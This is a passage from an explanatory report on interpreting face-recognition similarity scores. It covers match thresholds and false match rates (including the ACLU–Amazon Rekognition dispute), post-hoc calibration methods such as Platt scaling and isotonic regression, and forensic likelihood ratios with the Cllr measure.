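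Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight with the highest scores, and a person looks through them. If the wanted person isn't in the database, all eight are wrong. Grother also describes a search, labelled as Clearview AI's version, that returns nothing at a threshold of 45. The operator may then lower the threshold to 42, which returns two leads with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. An operator who lowers the threshold whenever a search returns nothing is in effect using the lower threshold, with its error rate.

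### What a poor threshold does

In a hypothetical system, the cosine similarities of impostor pairs and genuine pairs are each normally distributed, with means of 0 and 0.7 respectively and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both.

| Threshold | False match rate | Genuine pairs missed | Expected false matches, 25,000 images | Expected false matches, 38.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 0.003% | 34 | 52,000 |
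| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.13% | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| 0.475 | 1 in 980,000 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1 billion | 16% | 0.00003 | 0.04 |

A threshold of 0.4 would suit a door lock, where each attempt involves one comparison and the user can easily try again. In a search of the large database, it would return about 1,200 wrong matches along with the right one. A threshold of 0.6 removes almost all the false matches, but the system then misses about one genuine pair in six. Real scores don't fit bell curves exactly. Twins, siblings and people whom a database lists under two names produce very high impostor scores, so raising the threshold removes fewer false matches than it does in the table.

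In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amazon argued publicly over the choice of threshold. The ACLU had used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of all members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, leaving the "confidence threshold" at its default of 80 per cent. The service wrongly matched 28 members. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, told newspaper readers that this setting counted a match "at 80 percent certainty or more".

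That reading is inconsistent with the ACLU's own figures. Searching for 535 members among 25,000 photographs takes 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the false match rate at the 80 per cent setting was about one in 480,000. Yet unless some member's own arrest photograph was in the set, every reported match was wrong. The "80 per cent" was neither the error rate nor the chance that a match was right.

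In its reply, which appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Amazon defended 80 per cent as a good default for general purposes but said it was wrong for public safety, for which it recommended 99 per cent. Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology* reports that the company also ran a similar test at 99 per cent, with more than 30 times as many faces, and misidentified no member of Congress.

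The ACLU responded by citing Amazon's own advice to customers. It said that in June 2017 Amazon and an Oregon county had published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold set at 85 per cent, and that Amazon's website showed 80 per cent for "Face-Based User Verification".

Amazon was right that a threshold of 99 was clearly safer for this kind of search, but a customer who followed its published example would not have used it. Amazon's finding of no false matches was also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the company again searched for 535 people, then by the 3/n rule the true rate of false matches could be up to 0.56 per cent of searches of some 750,000 faces. On the simple search formula, that rate could mean a false match in a quarter of searches of a database as large as Florida's. And because nobody in the test should have matched, it can't show how many genuine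 matches the stricter setting would miss.

### Is this match right?

The main objection to the threshold view is that a border guard or detective wants to know what share of accepted pairs are impostors, which the false match rate doesn't measure. The false match rate is the share of impostor pairs that the system accepts. The share of accepted pairs that are impostors also depends on how many impostors turn up.

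At a hypothetical checkpoint, one traveller in 1,000 carries someone else's passport, and the system has a false match rate of one in 100,000 and a false non-match rate of 1 per cent. Of ten million travellers, 10,000 are impostors. On average, 0.1 of them gets through, along with about 9.9 million honest travellers, so about one match in 100 million is wrong. The true figure is worse because real impostors tend to pick passports of people they resemble. In the Florida example, the false match rate was ten times lower, yet about 38 of every 39 matches were wrong.

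A threshold also discards information. A pair that barely reaches it gets the same "match" as one far above it, though the higher score is stronger evidence. Brown and Russell criticise the score itself as well. In their experiments, two pairs with the same cosine similarity had different chances of being genuine, depending on where their embeddings lay. Even someone who knows the exact score and the base rate may therefore have only an average probability over dissimilar cases.

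Testers can fairly reply that they don't know the base rate. It differs between an airport and a murder inquiry, and a laboratory can't measure it for either. An operator can at least apply a false match rate in a new place if the faces and cameras are similar. For investigations, Grother leaves the rest to a human reviewer, who examines the candidates and the facts of the case and may decide that there is no answer. On this account, the false alarm rate depends on both the algorithm and the reviewer.

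The reply is right about what a test can measure, but it depends heavily on the reviewer. Grother himself considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, so the reviewer has to contribute mainly by checking other evidence, such as where the candidate was that day. But British police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators had acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

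## The view that a score becomes a probability once it is calibrated

A developer with enough labelled pairs can find out what a score of 0.5 means by measuring what fraction of the pairs with that score are genuine. Post-hoc calibration extends this estimate to every score. The developer leaves the network unchanged and adds a small function, the calibration map, that converts a score into an estimated probability of a match. Fitting the map requires only scores and correct answers, so the score can be a cosine, a sigmoid output or a vendor's number between 0 and 19,000. People who hold this view agree that a raw output is only a score, but they think calibration can give a border guard a probability as well as a threshold.

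### Fitting a map and testing it

The developer first sets aside labelled image pairs of people who weren't in the training set. Training pulls each training identity's images together, so the network separates those people better than it separates strangers, and a map fitted to their scores would be overconfident on everyone else. The pairs used to fit the map should also show different people from the pairs used to test it. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) applies this rule to thresholds in its experiments. It uses each identity for either calibration or evaluation, and calibrates each face recogniser separately on that recogniser's cosines.

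Next, the developer picks a family of maps and searches it for the map with the lowest average cross-entropy on the first set of pairs. The developer then freezes the network and the map, runs both on the second set, and draws a reliability diagram, preferably with error bars, as Lane does. If 500 test pairs have outputs near 0.88, the standard error of their match rate is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 500), or about 0.015. An observed rate of 0.86 would therefore be compatible with calibration, but 0.80 would not.

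### Platt scaling, and what a cosine of 0.5 means

The best-known map dates from 1999, when John Platt wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose scores have no fixed range. Platt scaling puts the score s through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ws + b))).

This is logistic regression with the score as its only input. Suppose a developer fits it to the cosines of 20,000 held-out pairs, half of them genuine, and gets w = 20 and b = −8.

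| Cosine | 20s − 8 | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.98 |

On this system, a cosine of 0.4 therefore means an even chance of a match, and at 0.5 a match is about seven times as likely as a non-match. About 500 of the held-out pairs have a cosine between 0.49 and 0.51, and if the map fits well, about 440 of them are genuine. A developer earlier used the same formula only to get scores between 0 and 1, but here the numbers 20 and −8 come from counted matches rather than the developer's preference.

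Platt scaling assumes that the log odds of a match rise in a straight line with the score. This is exactly true if genuine and impostor scores follow bell curves of equal width. In the example, means of 0.6 and 0.2 and a shared standard deviation of 0.14 would produce the fitted numbers. Many other pairs of distributions give the same straight line, as *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) points out.

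The method needs little data because it estimates only two numbers. In the example, 500 pairs would typically put the slope within about 10 per cent of its true value. However, the map also extrapolates to scores that few or no impostor pairs reach. At a cosine of 0.8 it gives a probability of 0.9997, but if the impostor scores follow their bell curve, the 10,000 impostor pairs contain on average only 0.1 pairs that score that high. The 0.9997 therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape, and a few pairs of twins could make it badly wrong.

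If every genuine pair in the held-out set outscores every impostor pair, cross-entropy has no minimum, just as when a network separates all its training pairs. Platt avoided this by replacing the label 1 with (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(N₀ + 2), where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. With 98 of each, the labels become 0.99 and 0.01.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The procedure goes through the held-out pairs in order of score and merges neighbours whenever their match rates are in the wrong order. It is easiest to follow with pairs already in bins:

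| Cosine | Pairs | Matches | Match rate | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two middle bins are out of order, so they merge into one with 35 matches in 100 pairs. If the merged rate had been below 0.10, the lowest bin would have joined them. The actual method starts with single pairs, each with a rate of 0 or 1, and merges neighbors until no rates are out of order. No non-decreasing map has a lower Brier score on the pairs used for the fit.

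This flexibility requires more data, because each step of the map is estimated only from the pairs that fall within it. With 100 pairs and a true rate of 0.5, a step's estimated rate has a standard error of 0.05, so a map with many reliable steps needs thousands of pairs. The steps also lose information, because cosines of 0.31 and 0.49 now both give 0.35. *WildFusion* (2024), which estimates the probability that two photographs show the same individual animal, avoids this loss by drawing a smooth, strictly increasing curve through the steps.

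Isotonic regression fails at the extremes in a different way from Platt scaling. It assigns a probability of exactly 0 to all the impostor pairs that score below the lowest genuine pair, and exactly 1 to all the genuine pairs that score above the highest impostor pair. A single later pair that contradicts either value makes the average cross-entropy infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues note that users commonly cut the outputs off slightly short of 0 and 1, but users then choose the cut-off rather than estimate it. If the bottom step contains 1,000 pairs and no matches, the 3/n rule only supports the conclusion that the probability of a match is below 0.3 per cent.

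### Maps for outputs that already look like probabilities

If the network ends in a sigmoid, the developer can work on the logit z instead. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks, divides it by one fitted number T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

With T = 2, an output of 0.98 becomes 0.88, and 0.02 becomes 0.12. A temperature below 1 pushes outputs towards 0 and 1. Fitting one number takes very little data, but the method assumes that the network is overconfident, or underconfident, by the same factor on both sides of 0.5. An output of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so the method can't help if only one in five such pairs match. It also doesn't suit a raw cosine, since every pair with a positive cosine would come out above 0.5. Extreme logits are divided by the same temperature as the rest, so with T = 2 a logit of 20 still gives 0.99995, however few pairs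 support that figure.

Beta calibration treats the two ends separately. Its formula is

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c))),

where p is the original output and a, b and c are fitted numbers. It assumes that the outputs of genuine pairs and those of impostor pairs each follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. The ratio of two such curves is a power of p times a power of 1 − p, and its logarithm gives the terms with a and b.

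Suppose a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0. An output of 0.99 stays at 0.99, but 0.01 rises to 0.09, a correction that no temperature could make. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) lists the simpler methods as special cases, with a = b giving Platt scaling on the logit, and a = b with c = 0 giving temperature scaling. With a = b = 1 and c = 0 the map changes nothing, so a network that is already calibrated can stay that way. Fitting three numbers still takes far less data than isotonic regression. But ln p is infinite at an output of exactly 0, and ln(1 − p) at an output of exactly 1, so the software must first move these outputs slightly inwards. It is safer to store the logits, because in 32-bit arithmetic every logit above about 17 produces an output of exactly 1.

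Platt scaling works poorly when applied directly to sigmoid outputs. Silva Filho and colleagues tried this on a deliberately overconfident model and found almost no improvement, because Platt scaling's S-shaped map pushes values away from the middle. Converting the outputs to logits first removes the problem.

### Which map works best

Berta and colleagues compared the maps on 2,184 yes-or-no prediction tasks, covering seven types of model and 104 tabular data sets. The figures are average changes on new cases, and negative changes are improvements.

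| Map | Fitted numbers | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.0018 | −0.0142 |
| Platt scaling on logits | 2 | −0.0026 | −0.0154 |
| Quadratic scaling | 3 | −0.0034 | −0.0181 |
| Isotonic regression | varies | −0.0025 | +0.0909 |

Isotonic regression was competitive on the Brier score, but it output some probabilities of zero, which made its cross-entropy very poor. Quadratic scaling, the paper's own method, adds a z² term to Platt scaling, which is the right correction when genuine and impostor scores follow normal distributions of different widths. It improved the Brier score nearly twice as much as temperature scaling did, and its cross-entropy was better than every other method's by a statistically significant margin. With few calibration cases, though, the maps with one, two and three parameters performed about equally.

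The extra term can make the probability of a match rise as the score falls at the low end. Suppose genuine cosines have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, impostor cosines have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and half the pairs are genuine. The exact log odds are then 37.5s² + 5s − 4.69. The probability of a match is 0.009 at a cosine of 0 but rises to 0.33 at −0.4, because the genuine distribution is wider and its tail falls off more slowly. Hardly any pair scores so low, but a system that treats its least similar faces as a possible match would be hard to defend. A developer should check that the fitted map never falls as the score rises.

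*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods and tested them on image classifiers as well as tabular data. Quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration ranked highest for yes-or-no tasks, while many binning methods made predictions worse. How much calibration helped depended on the model. For older types of model on tabular data, no method consistently beat the uncalibrated outputs. In 13 image experiments, the uncalibrated network beat fewer than a fifth of the competing methods on average, and Platt scaling on logits beat more than four fifths. These results are a reason to try a smooth map with two or three fitted parameters first, but none of the experiments used pairs of faces, so the map would still need to be tested on them.

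Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, argue that the usual method of fitting, minimising cross-entropy or squared error on a calibration set, risks overfitting. This is a real danger for classifiers with hundreds of categories and flexible maps. It is less of a concern in the yes-or-no results, where the best maps were fitted with cross-entropy and have at most three parameters.

Another recent method drops the separate fitting stage. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) treats the network's last layer as the calibration map and trains it together with the other layers, but at a slower rate. On photographs in 100 categories, the Brier score, summed over the categories, was 0.41, against 0.53 for an ordinary network with temperature scaling. Accuracy also rose from 65 to 70 per cent, so better calibration accounts for only part of the gain. On a set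 with ten categories, temperature scaling was slightly better, scoring 0.15 against 0.16. On 40 yes-or-no questions about single faces, the new method was slightly better, averaging 0.14 against 0.15. It requires retraining the network, which a police force or airport that has bought a finished product can't do.

### What a map cannot change

An increasing map keeps the pairs in the same order, so it can remove calibration loss but not refinement loss. Isotonic regression may even increase refinement loss by creating ties. Reordering the pairs requires more information, such as the position of the embeddings, which Brown and Russell use.

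The probabilities also hold only for pairs like those in the calibration set. In the cosine example, half of those pairs were genuine. If only one pair in 1,000 is genuine where the system operates, the log odds at every score drop by 6.9, because the overall odds of a genuine pair fall from even to 1 to 999. A cosine of 0.5 then has log odds of 2 − 6.9 = −4.9, and the probability falls from 88 per cent to 0.7 per cent. An operator who knows the new base rate can make this correction without refitting the map.

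The correction is valid only if genuine and impostor pairs each score as they did when it was fitted, so a new camera requires new labelled pairs. Blur and bad lighting also change the scores. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean photographs and then applied it to corrupted versions of the test images. The Brier score rose from 0.15 to 0.41. Much of that increase reflects a fall in accuracy from 90 to 74 per cent. But a more flexible map reached 0.36 with practically the same accuracy, which suggests that the fitted temperature no longer suited the images.

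### When people disagree about the right answer

All these methods treat the labels as the truth. Two papers from 2026 examine cases with no single true label, only a spread of human judgements. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used small photographs, each sorted into one of ten categories by about 51 people. Usually only the majority's choice is kept, so if 70 per cent of people see a cat in a blurred picture and 30 per cent see a dog, the label is "cat". When the calibration set contains many such pictures, fitting to these labels favours outputs near 1 where the spread of opinion would justify 0.7.

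Tao and colleagues measured calibration against answers drawn at random from the human votes. For one network, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29 per cent. Fitting to all the votes raised the temperature to 3.18 and lowered the ECE to 1.51 per cent. Using a separate temperature for each image didn't help when the labels were majority votes. But a single randomly chosen vote per photograph worked about as well as all 51, because over many photographs the single votes occur in the right proportions.

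Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same kind of gap in all nine combinations of model and data tested. Fitting to majority labels instead of the full spread of labels raised the Brier score by 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, and by 0.045 to 0.134 for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, where people disagree far more. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the gap comes from the labels and not from the choice of calibration map.

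Identity labels are different, because two photographs either show one person or they don't, whatever viewers think. If 70 per cent of the blurred pairs with a certain score are genuine, then 70 per cent are labelled genuine, and the map assigns that score a probability of 0.7. This works only if the labels come from records of who was photographed. If a panel voted on the pairs, each hard pair would get the majority's answer as its label, and the problem with the cats and dogs would return.

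Records also contain errors, and these matter most at high scores. Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 genuine pairs and 10 million impostor pairs, and one impostor label in 100,000 is wrong because a person appears under two names. The 100 mislabelled pairs score as high as genuine ones. About one in 100 high-scoring pairs is then wrongly labelled "no match", so a map fitted to the labels levels off near 0.99 even if all of those pairs are matches. Checking the highest-scoring impostor pairs by hand before fitting the map would catch most of these errors.

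## The view that the output should be reported as strength of evidence

A calibrated output of 0.88 depends on both how alike the two faces are and how common genuine pairs were in the calibration set. Only the first comes from the photographs, so forensic scientists want the system to report it separately, as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 100 means that the score is 100 times more probable for a genuine pair than for an impostor pair; 1/100 favours a non-match equally strongly, and 1 favours neither. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2026) describes how the expert gives this ratio in court, while the judge or jury estimates from the rest of the case how likely a match was beforehand and then uses the ratio to update that estimate.

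Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink (2026), in *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, call a bare similarity score from a network such as ArcFace "not forensically meaningful". They report that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) and the international standard ISO 21043 both recommend likelihood ratios. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, also objects to verdicts such as "identification" and "probable identification", because they amount to probabilities that two items share a source, which an examiner can't reach without assuming a base rate.

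### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule, which the derivation of the sigmoid used, is simpler when written in odds. With f₁(s) and f₀(s) for the densities of a score s among genuine and impostor pairs, and π for the base rate, it reads

P(match | s) / P(non-match | s) = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)],

or, in words,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The logit of a calibrated output is the logarithm of the left-hand side, so

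z = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(prior odds among the training pairs).

Subtracting the log prior odds of the training pairs from the logit leaves the log likelihood ratio. Adding the log prior odds for the place where the system operates then gives the log odds of a match there. If a developer has recalibrated the network, the prior odds to subtract are those of the calibration pairs. If half of those pairs were genuine, their log prior odds are ln 1 = 0, so the logit is already the log likelihood ratio.

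Suppose a calibrated network, trained on equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, outputs 0.99. The odds are 0.99/0.01 = 99, so the likelihood ratio is also 99.

| Setting | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, half the pairs genuine | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 1 pair in 1,000 genuine | 1/999 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Gate where 99 in 100 travellers are who they claim to be | 99 | 9,801 | 0.9999 |

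All three rows have the same photographs and the same output. In the second row, a genuine pair is 99 times as likely as an impostor pair to get this output, but there are 999 times as many impostor pairs. Among pairs with this output, impostor pairs therefore outnumber genuine pairs by about ten to one.

The training mix matters just as much. If only one training pair in ten was genuine, the prior odds in training were 1/9, and the same output of 0.99 means a likelihood ratio of 99 × 9 = 891. If one pair in 1,000 is genuine in use, the probability of a match is 0.47 instead of 0.09. A customer who doesn't know the training mix can't make this correction.

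An accept-or-reject decision also has a likelihood ratio, which *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023) defines as the share of same-source comparisons that receive the decision divided by the share of different-source comparisons that do. For a face system's "match" decision, this is (1 − FNMR)/FMR. The earlier hypothetical system with bell-curve cosines (means of 0 and 0.7, standard deviation 0.1) had a false match rate of one in 32,000 at a threshold of 0.4 and missed very few genuine pairs, so its "match" has a likelihood ratio of about 32,000.

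The likelihood ratio of 32,000 is for the accepted pairs taken together. In this system, a single pair with cosine s has a log likelihood ratio of 70(s − 0.35), which is 3.5 at the threshold. A pair that only just passes therefore has a likelihood ratio of 33, and applying the 32,000 figure to it would overstate the evidence almost a thousandfold.

### When the correction fails

As with a recalibrated score, the correction holds only if genuine and impostor pairs each have the same distribution of scores as before. A new camera or different impostors can change these distributions. If the impostors at a gate are look-alikes who receive an output near 0.99 ten times as often as the random strangers in the training pairs, the likelihood ratio falls from 99 to 9.9. The probability of a match is still 0.999 at the gate in the table, but where one pair in 1,000 is genuine, it drops from 9 per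 cent to 1 per cent.

The correction also cannot fix a miscalibrated network. If only 90 per cent of the pairs with an output of 0.99 are genuine in a balanced test, the likelihood ratio is 9. A correction that starts from 99, the ratio the output implies, will give odds 11 times too high whatever the proportion of genuine pairs in use.

### From a face score to a likelihood ratio

An analyst can estimate the two densities directly, by fitting one curve to the scores of many known genuine pairs and another to the scores of many known impostor pairs, and then divide one curve by the other. Or the analyst can fit a probability map, usually by Platt scaling, and divide the resulting odds by the prior odds of the calibration set. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) uses the second method for software that infers from a phone's records whether, for example,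 someone was running or in a car. The prior odds are the number of training samples of one activity divided by the number of the other.

The Platt map in the earlier example had a logit of 20s − 8 and was fitted to equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs. A cosine of 0.5 therefore has a likelihood ratio of e² = 7.4, and a cosine of 0.6 has one of e⁴ = 55.

Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and Worring (2020), in *Likelihood Ratios for Deep Neural Networks in Face Comparison*, tested three open-source face systems, OpenFace, SeetaFace and FaceNet. They fitted the curves in several ways, including the Weibull distribution, which is a family of curves with a fixed formula, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every observed score and adds the bumps up, and isotonic regression. They also compared the software with forensic examiners. On poor frontal images the software made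 no false matches (a specificity of 100 per cent, against 86 per cent for the examiners), but on good images the examiners did better. The software and the examiners ranked the pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of around 80 per cent.

Kernel density estimation follows the data closely, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher score gets a higher likelihood ratio, as *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) notes. The risk is greatest at very high scores, where a single unusual impostor pair can make the ratio dip.

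Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, used the same method to turn cosines into probabilities, assuming that genuine and impostor pairs are equally common, so that the probability is LR/(1 + LR). They tested it with five face networks on four public sets of photographs, using different people for fitting and testing. The expected calibration error ranged from 0.06 to 2.9 per cent, but the error in the worst bin ranged from 4 to 55 percentage points. Some of those bins held very few pairs, because hardly any pairs of easy photographs get middling scores.

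When there are several photographs of a suspect, Neto and colleagues multiply the likelihood ratios. On the hardest set, at a false match rate of one in 1,000, using five reference photographs instead of one cut the ArcFace network's missed matches from 10.1 to 2.6 per cent. But multiplication is correct only if the scores are independent within each class, and a stranger who resembles the suspect in one photograph will tend to do so in the others. If two photographs were copies of each other, a ratio of 99 would become 9,801 without any new evidence.

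A bound on the likelihood ratio can expose exaggerated ratios. At every score where the ratio is K or more, f₀ is at most f₁/K. Because f₁ integrates to at most 1 over those scores, at most 1/K of impostor pairs can have a ratio of K or more. So if a system gives ratios above 1,000 to one impostor pair in 200, and the test is large enough to rule out chance, its ratios are too high.

Neto and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a probability of 0.999 to get a false match rate of one in 1,000. By the bound above, this guarantees a rate no higher than about one in 1,000, but the real rate may be far lower. For the bell curves above, it would be about one in 280,000, so the system would reject more genuine pairs than its operator intended.

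### Cllr, the cost of a misleading ratio

The usual measure for a set of likelihood ratios is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr. It comes from speaker recognition, where Brümmer and du Preez (2006) wanted to evaluate systems whose developers don't know in what application, and so at what base rate, someone will use them. They showed that the measure amounts to an expected cost over a range of applications, and tried it on three speaker detection systems. Mantasari, Günther and Wallace (2014), in *Score Calibration in Face Recognition*, applied it to faces. With N₁ genuine and N₀ impostor pairs, the formula is

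Cllr = ½ [ (1/N₁) Σ log₂(1 + 1/LR) + (1/N₀) Σ log₂(1 + LR) ],

where the first sum runs over the genuine pairs and the second over the impostor pairs.

This is cross-entropy again. At prior odds of 1, a likelihood ratio LR implies a match probability p = LR/(1 + LR), and the two terms are the penalties −log₂ p and −log₂(1 − p). *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) states the equivalence in these terms. The only differences from the training loss are the base of the logarithm and the equal weight given to the two classes, however many pairs each contains.

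A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and one that always reports a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. An impostor pair with a ratio of 2 receives a penalty of 1.6, and one with a ratio of 100 receives a penalty of 6.7. Suppose a system gives a high ratio to 99 per cent of genuine pairs and 1 per cent of impostor pairs, and the inverse of that ratio to all the others. The correct high ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99, which gives a Cllr of 0.081. If the system reports 9,999 instead, it separates the pairs as well as before, but its Cllr rises to 0.133.

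The difference of 0.052 is the part of Cllr due to miscalibration. On real data, analysts find this part by fitting isotonic regression to the test scores themselves, which gives the lowest Cllr that any non-decreasing map could reach (Cllr-min). They then subtract Cllr-min from the actual Cllr.

van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated likelihood-ratio systems up to October 2022. Of these, 80 reported Cllr in some form, and only 45 of the 80 also gave Cllr-min. The values for face comparison ran from 0.12 to 1.66. A system at the upper end does more harm than good at even prior odds, because a court would be better off with a system that always answered 1. But the studies used different photographs, so the range mostly can't show which method is best, and van Lierop and colleagues conclude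 that the literature doesn't yet establish what a good value is. They recommend shared public test sets.

Cllr is also calculated at even prior odds, which suit few real cases. The empirical cross-entropy plot, which van Lierop and colleagues describe as a generalisation of Cllr, shows the same measure of cost at other prior odds. When the prior odds are low, impostor pairs account for most of the cost, so a system that occasionally gives strangers a high likelihood ratio scores much worse.

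### Which population, and which images

Critics of likelihood ratios point out that the ratio depends on whom the analyst counts as a possible alternative. *From understanding to justifying* (2024) describes the face examiner's question as how probable the observed features are if they come from one person, relative to if they come from two different people "from the relevant population", which somebody has to choose.

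A hypothetical town has 20,000 adults, of whom 1,000 are men of the suspect's age and ancestry. Among genuine pairs, 20 per cent score in a certain range. The suspect's photograph also scores in that range against one in 500 of those men and nobody else in town. With the 1,000 men as the comparison population, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 × 500 = 100. With the whole town, where one adult in 10,000 scores in the range, it is 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000.

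Both figures are correct if the court uses the matching prior. With no other evidence, the prior odds are about 1 in 20,000 for the whole town and 1 in 1,000 for the group of men. Either way the posterior odds are 0.1, a probability of 9 per cent. If the court combines the 2,000 with the 1 in 1,000, for example because a witness has already described a man of that age and ancestry, it wrongly gets posterior odds of 2, a probability of 67 per cent. An expert therefore has to state the population along with the ratio, or the court can't choose the right prior.

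Small changes in the training data can also affect the likelihood ratio. *Biometric score calibration for forensic face recognition* computed likelihood ratios for a speaker, a face and a fingerprint system using different training sets, and found that the ratios varied significantly.

Image type poses the same problem. A cosine of 0.4 between a sharp passport photograph and a dim frame from a shop camera may be strong evidence that they show the same person, while the same score between two passport photographs may point to different people. The usual remedy is to calibrate on pairs like those in the case. Mantasari and colleagues did this by including image categories in the calibration. In tests on three public collections reported in *Calibration of score based likelihood ratio estimation*, calibrating by image quality or by facial features worked better than using a single map for all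 images.

Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, extended the method to cases where the examiner has several photographs of a suspect and many frames of video. They used software to label each face for attributes such as head angle, glasses, beard and headgear, and to measure its image quality. They then paired the most similar frames and photographs, and built the two score distributions from other pairs with the same attributes and quality. They checked the method on an ENFSI proficiency test that 18 participants had taken. They report that careful pairing can lower Cllr significantly. Sharpening the faces first with CodeFormer, an AI program that restores blurred portraits, made the results less reliable, perhaps because such programs add plausible detail that the camera did not record.

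The reply is limited by the amount of calibration data. Fewer pairs are available when they must closely resemble the case, and a few hundred impostor pairs are too few to support a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

### What a score leaves out

A similarity score can miss how rare the shared features are, as DNA shows most clearly. If two samples have the same profile, and a share γ of the population has it, the likelihood ratio is 1/γ. The ratio is ten for a profile that one person in ten has and a million for a profile that one in a million has, but a score that measured only how alike the samples are would be the same in both cases. Likewise, two faces that share an unusual shape are stronger evidence of a match than two ordinary faces with the same cosine similarity, unless the embeddings happen to reflect rarity. Some forensic scientists conclude that courts should not use ratios based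 on such scores at all.

Vergeer replies that a calibrated score is still better than no score. The argument is easy to see for the Brier score. Let P(s) be the true share of matches among pairs with score s. A court that relied on the base rate alone would have an expected Brier score of π(1 − π), and

π(1 − π) = (expected Brier score of P(s)) + (variance of P(s)).

A variance can't be negative, so using the score never makes things worse on average. Using all the measurements behind the score can only increase the variance, so ratios that model the measurements directly do better in theory. But these are averages over many cases, and a suspect with a very common face still gets a ratio that is too high, while others get one that is too low.

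Modelling the measurements directly is hard. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, tried it on glass, using laser measurements of chemical elements in 1,053 panes. The standard model assumes that the measurements follow bell curves, both within a pane and between panes, and it gives badly calibrated ratios when they don't. Vergeer trained the model like a neural network, with Cllr as the loss. On average, this improved Cllr by a factor of 4.5 over earlier systems that also model the measurements directly, but the best existing system for such data was better by a factor of 1.5. A face embedding typically has hundreds of numbers, compared with 18 for the glass, so the simpler score is likely to remain the practical choice for faces for some time.

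### Reading the ratio

People can easily mistake "the score is 99 times more probable if these are the same person" for "these are 99 times more likely to be the same person than not". The second statement follows from the first only if the prior odds are even. When one pair in 1,000 is genuine, the mistake turns a probability of 9 per cent into 99 per cent. Neto and colleagues found a related problem in an earlier software method that used the likelihood ratio itself as a measure of confidence. On the hardest photographs, its expected calibration error was between 15 and 25 per cent, compared with at most 2.9 per cent for their own method.

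An expert can reduce the risk by showing what the ratio implies at several prior odds, as in the table of three settings above. Lund and Iyer's deeper objection was that Bayesian theory covers a person's own decisions and doesn't justify handing one person's ratio to another. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, dispute this. The objection has some force, because the ratio depends on the expert's choices of population and model but doesn't show them. But a calibrated probability depends on the same choices, and also on a base rate that the court never agreed to.

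Many examiners avoid numbers and use phrases such as "strong support", which some guidelines tie to ranges of likelihood ratios. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, tested whether these phrases match the strength of the evidence. They reanalysed studies in which examiners had judged pairs of faces with known answers. They summarised all the examiners' answers for each pair as a position on a scale of support, then calculated how much more often genuine pairs land at that position than impostor pairs do.

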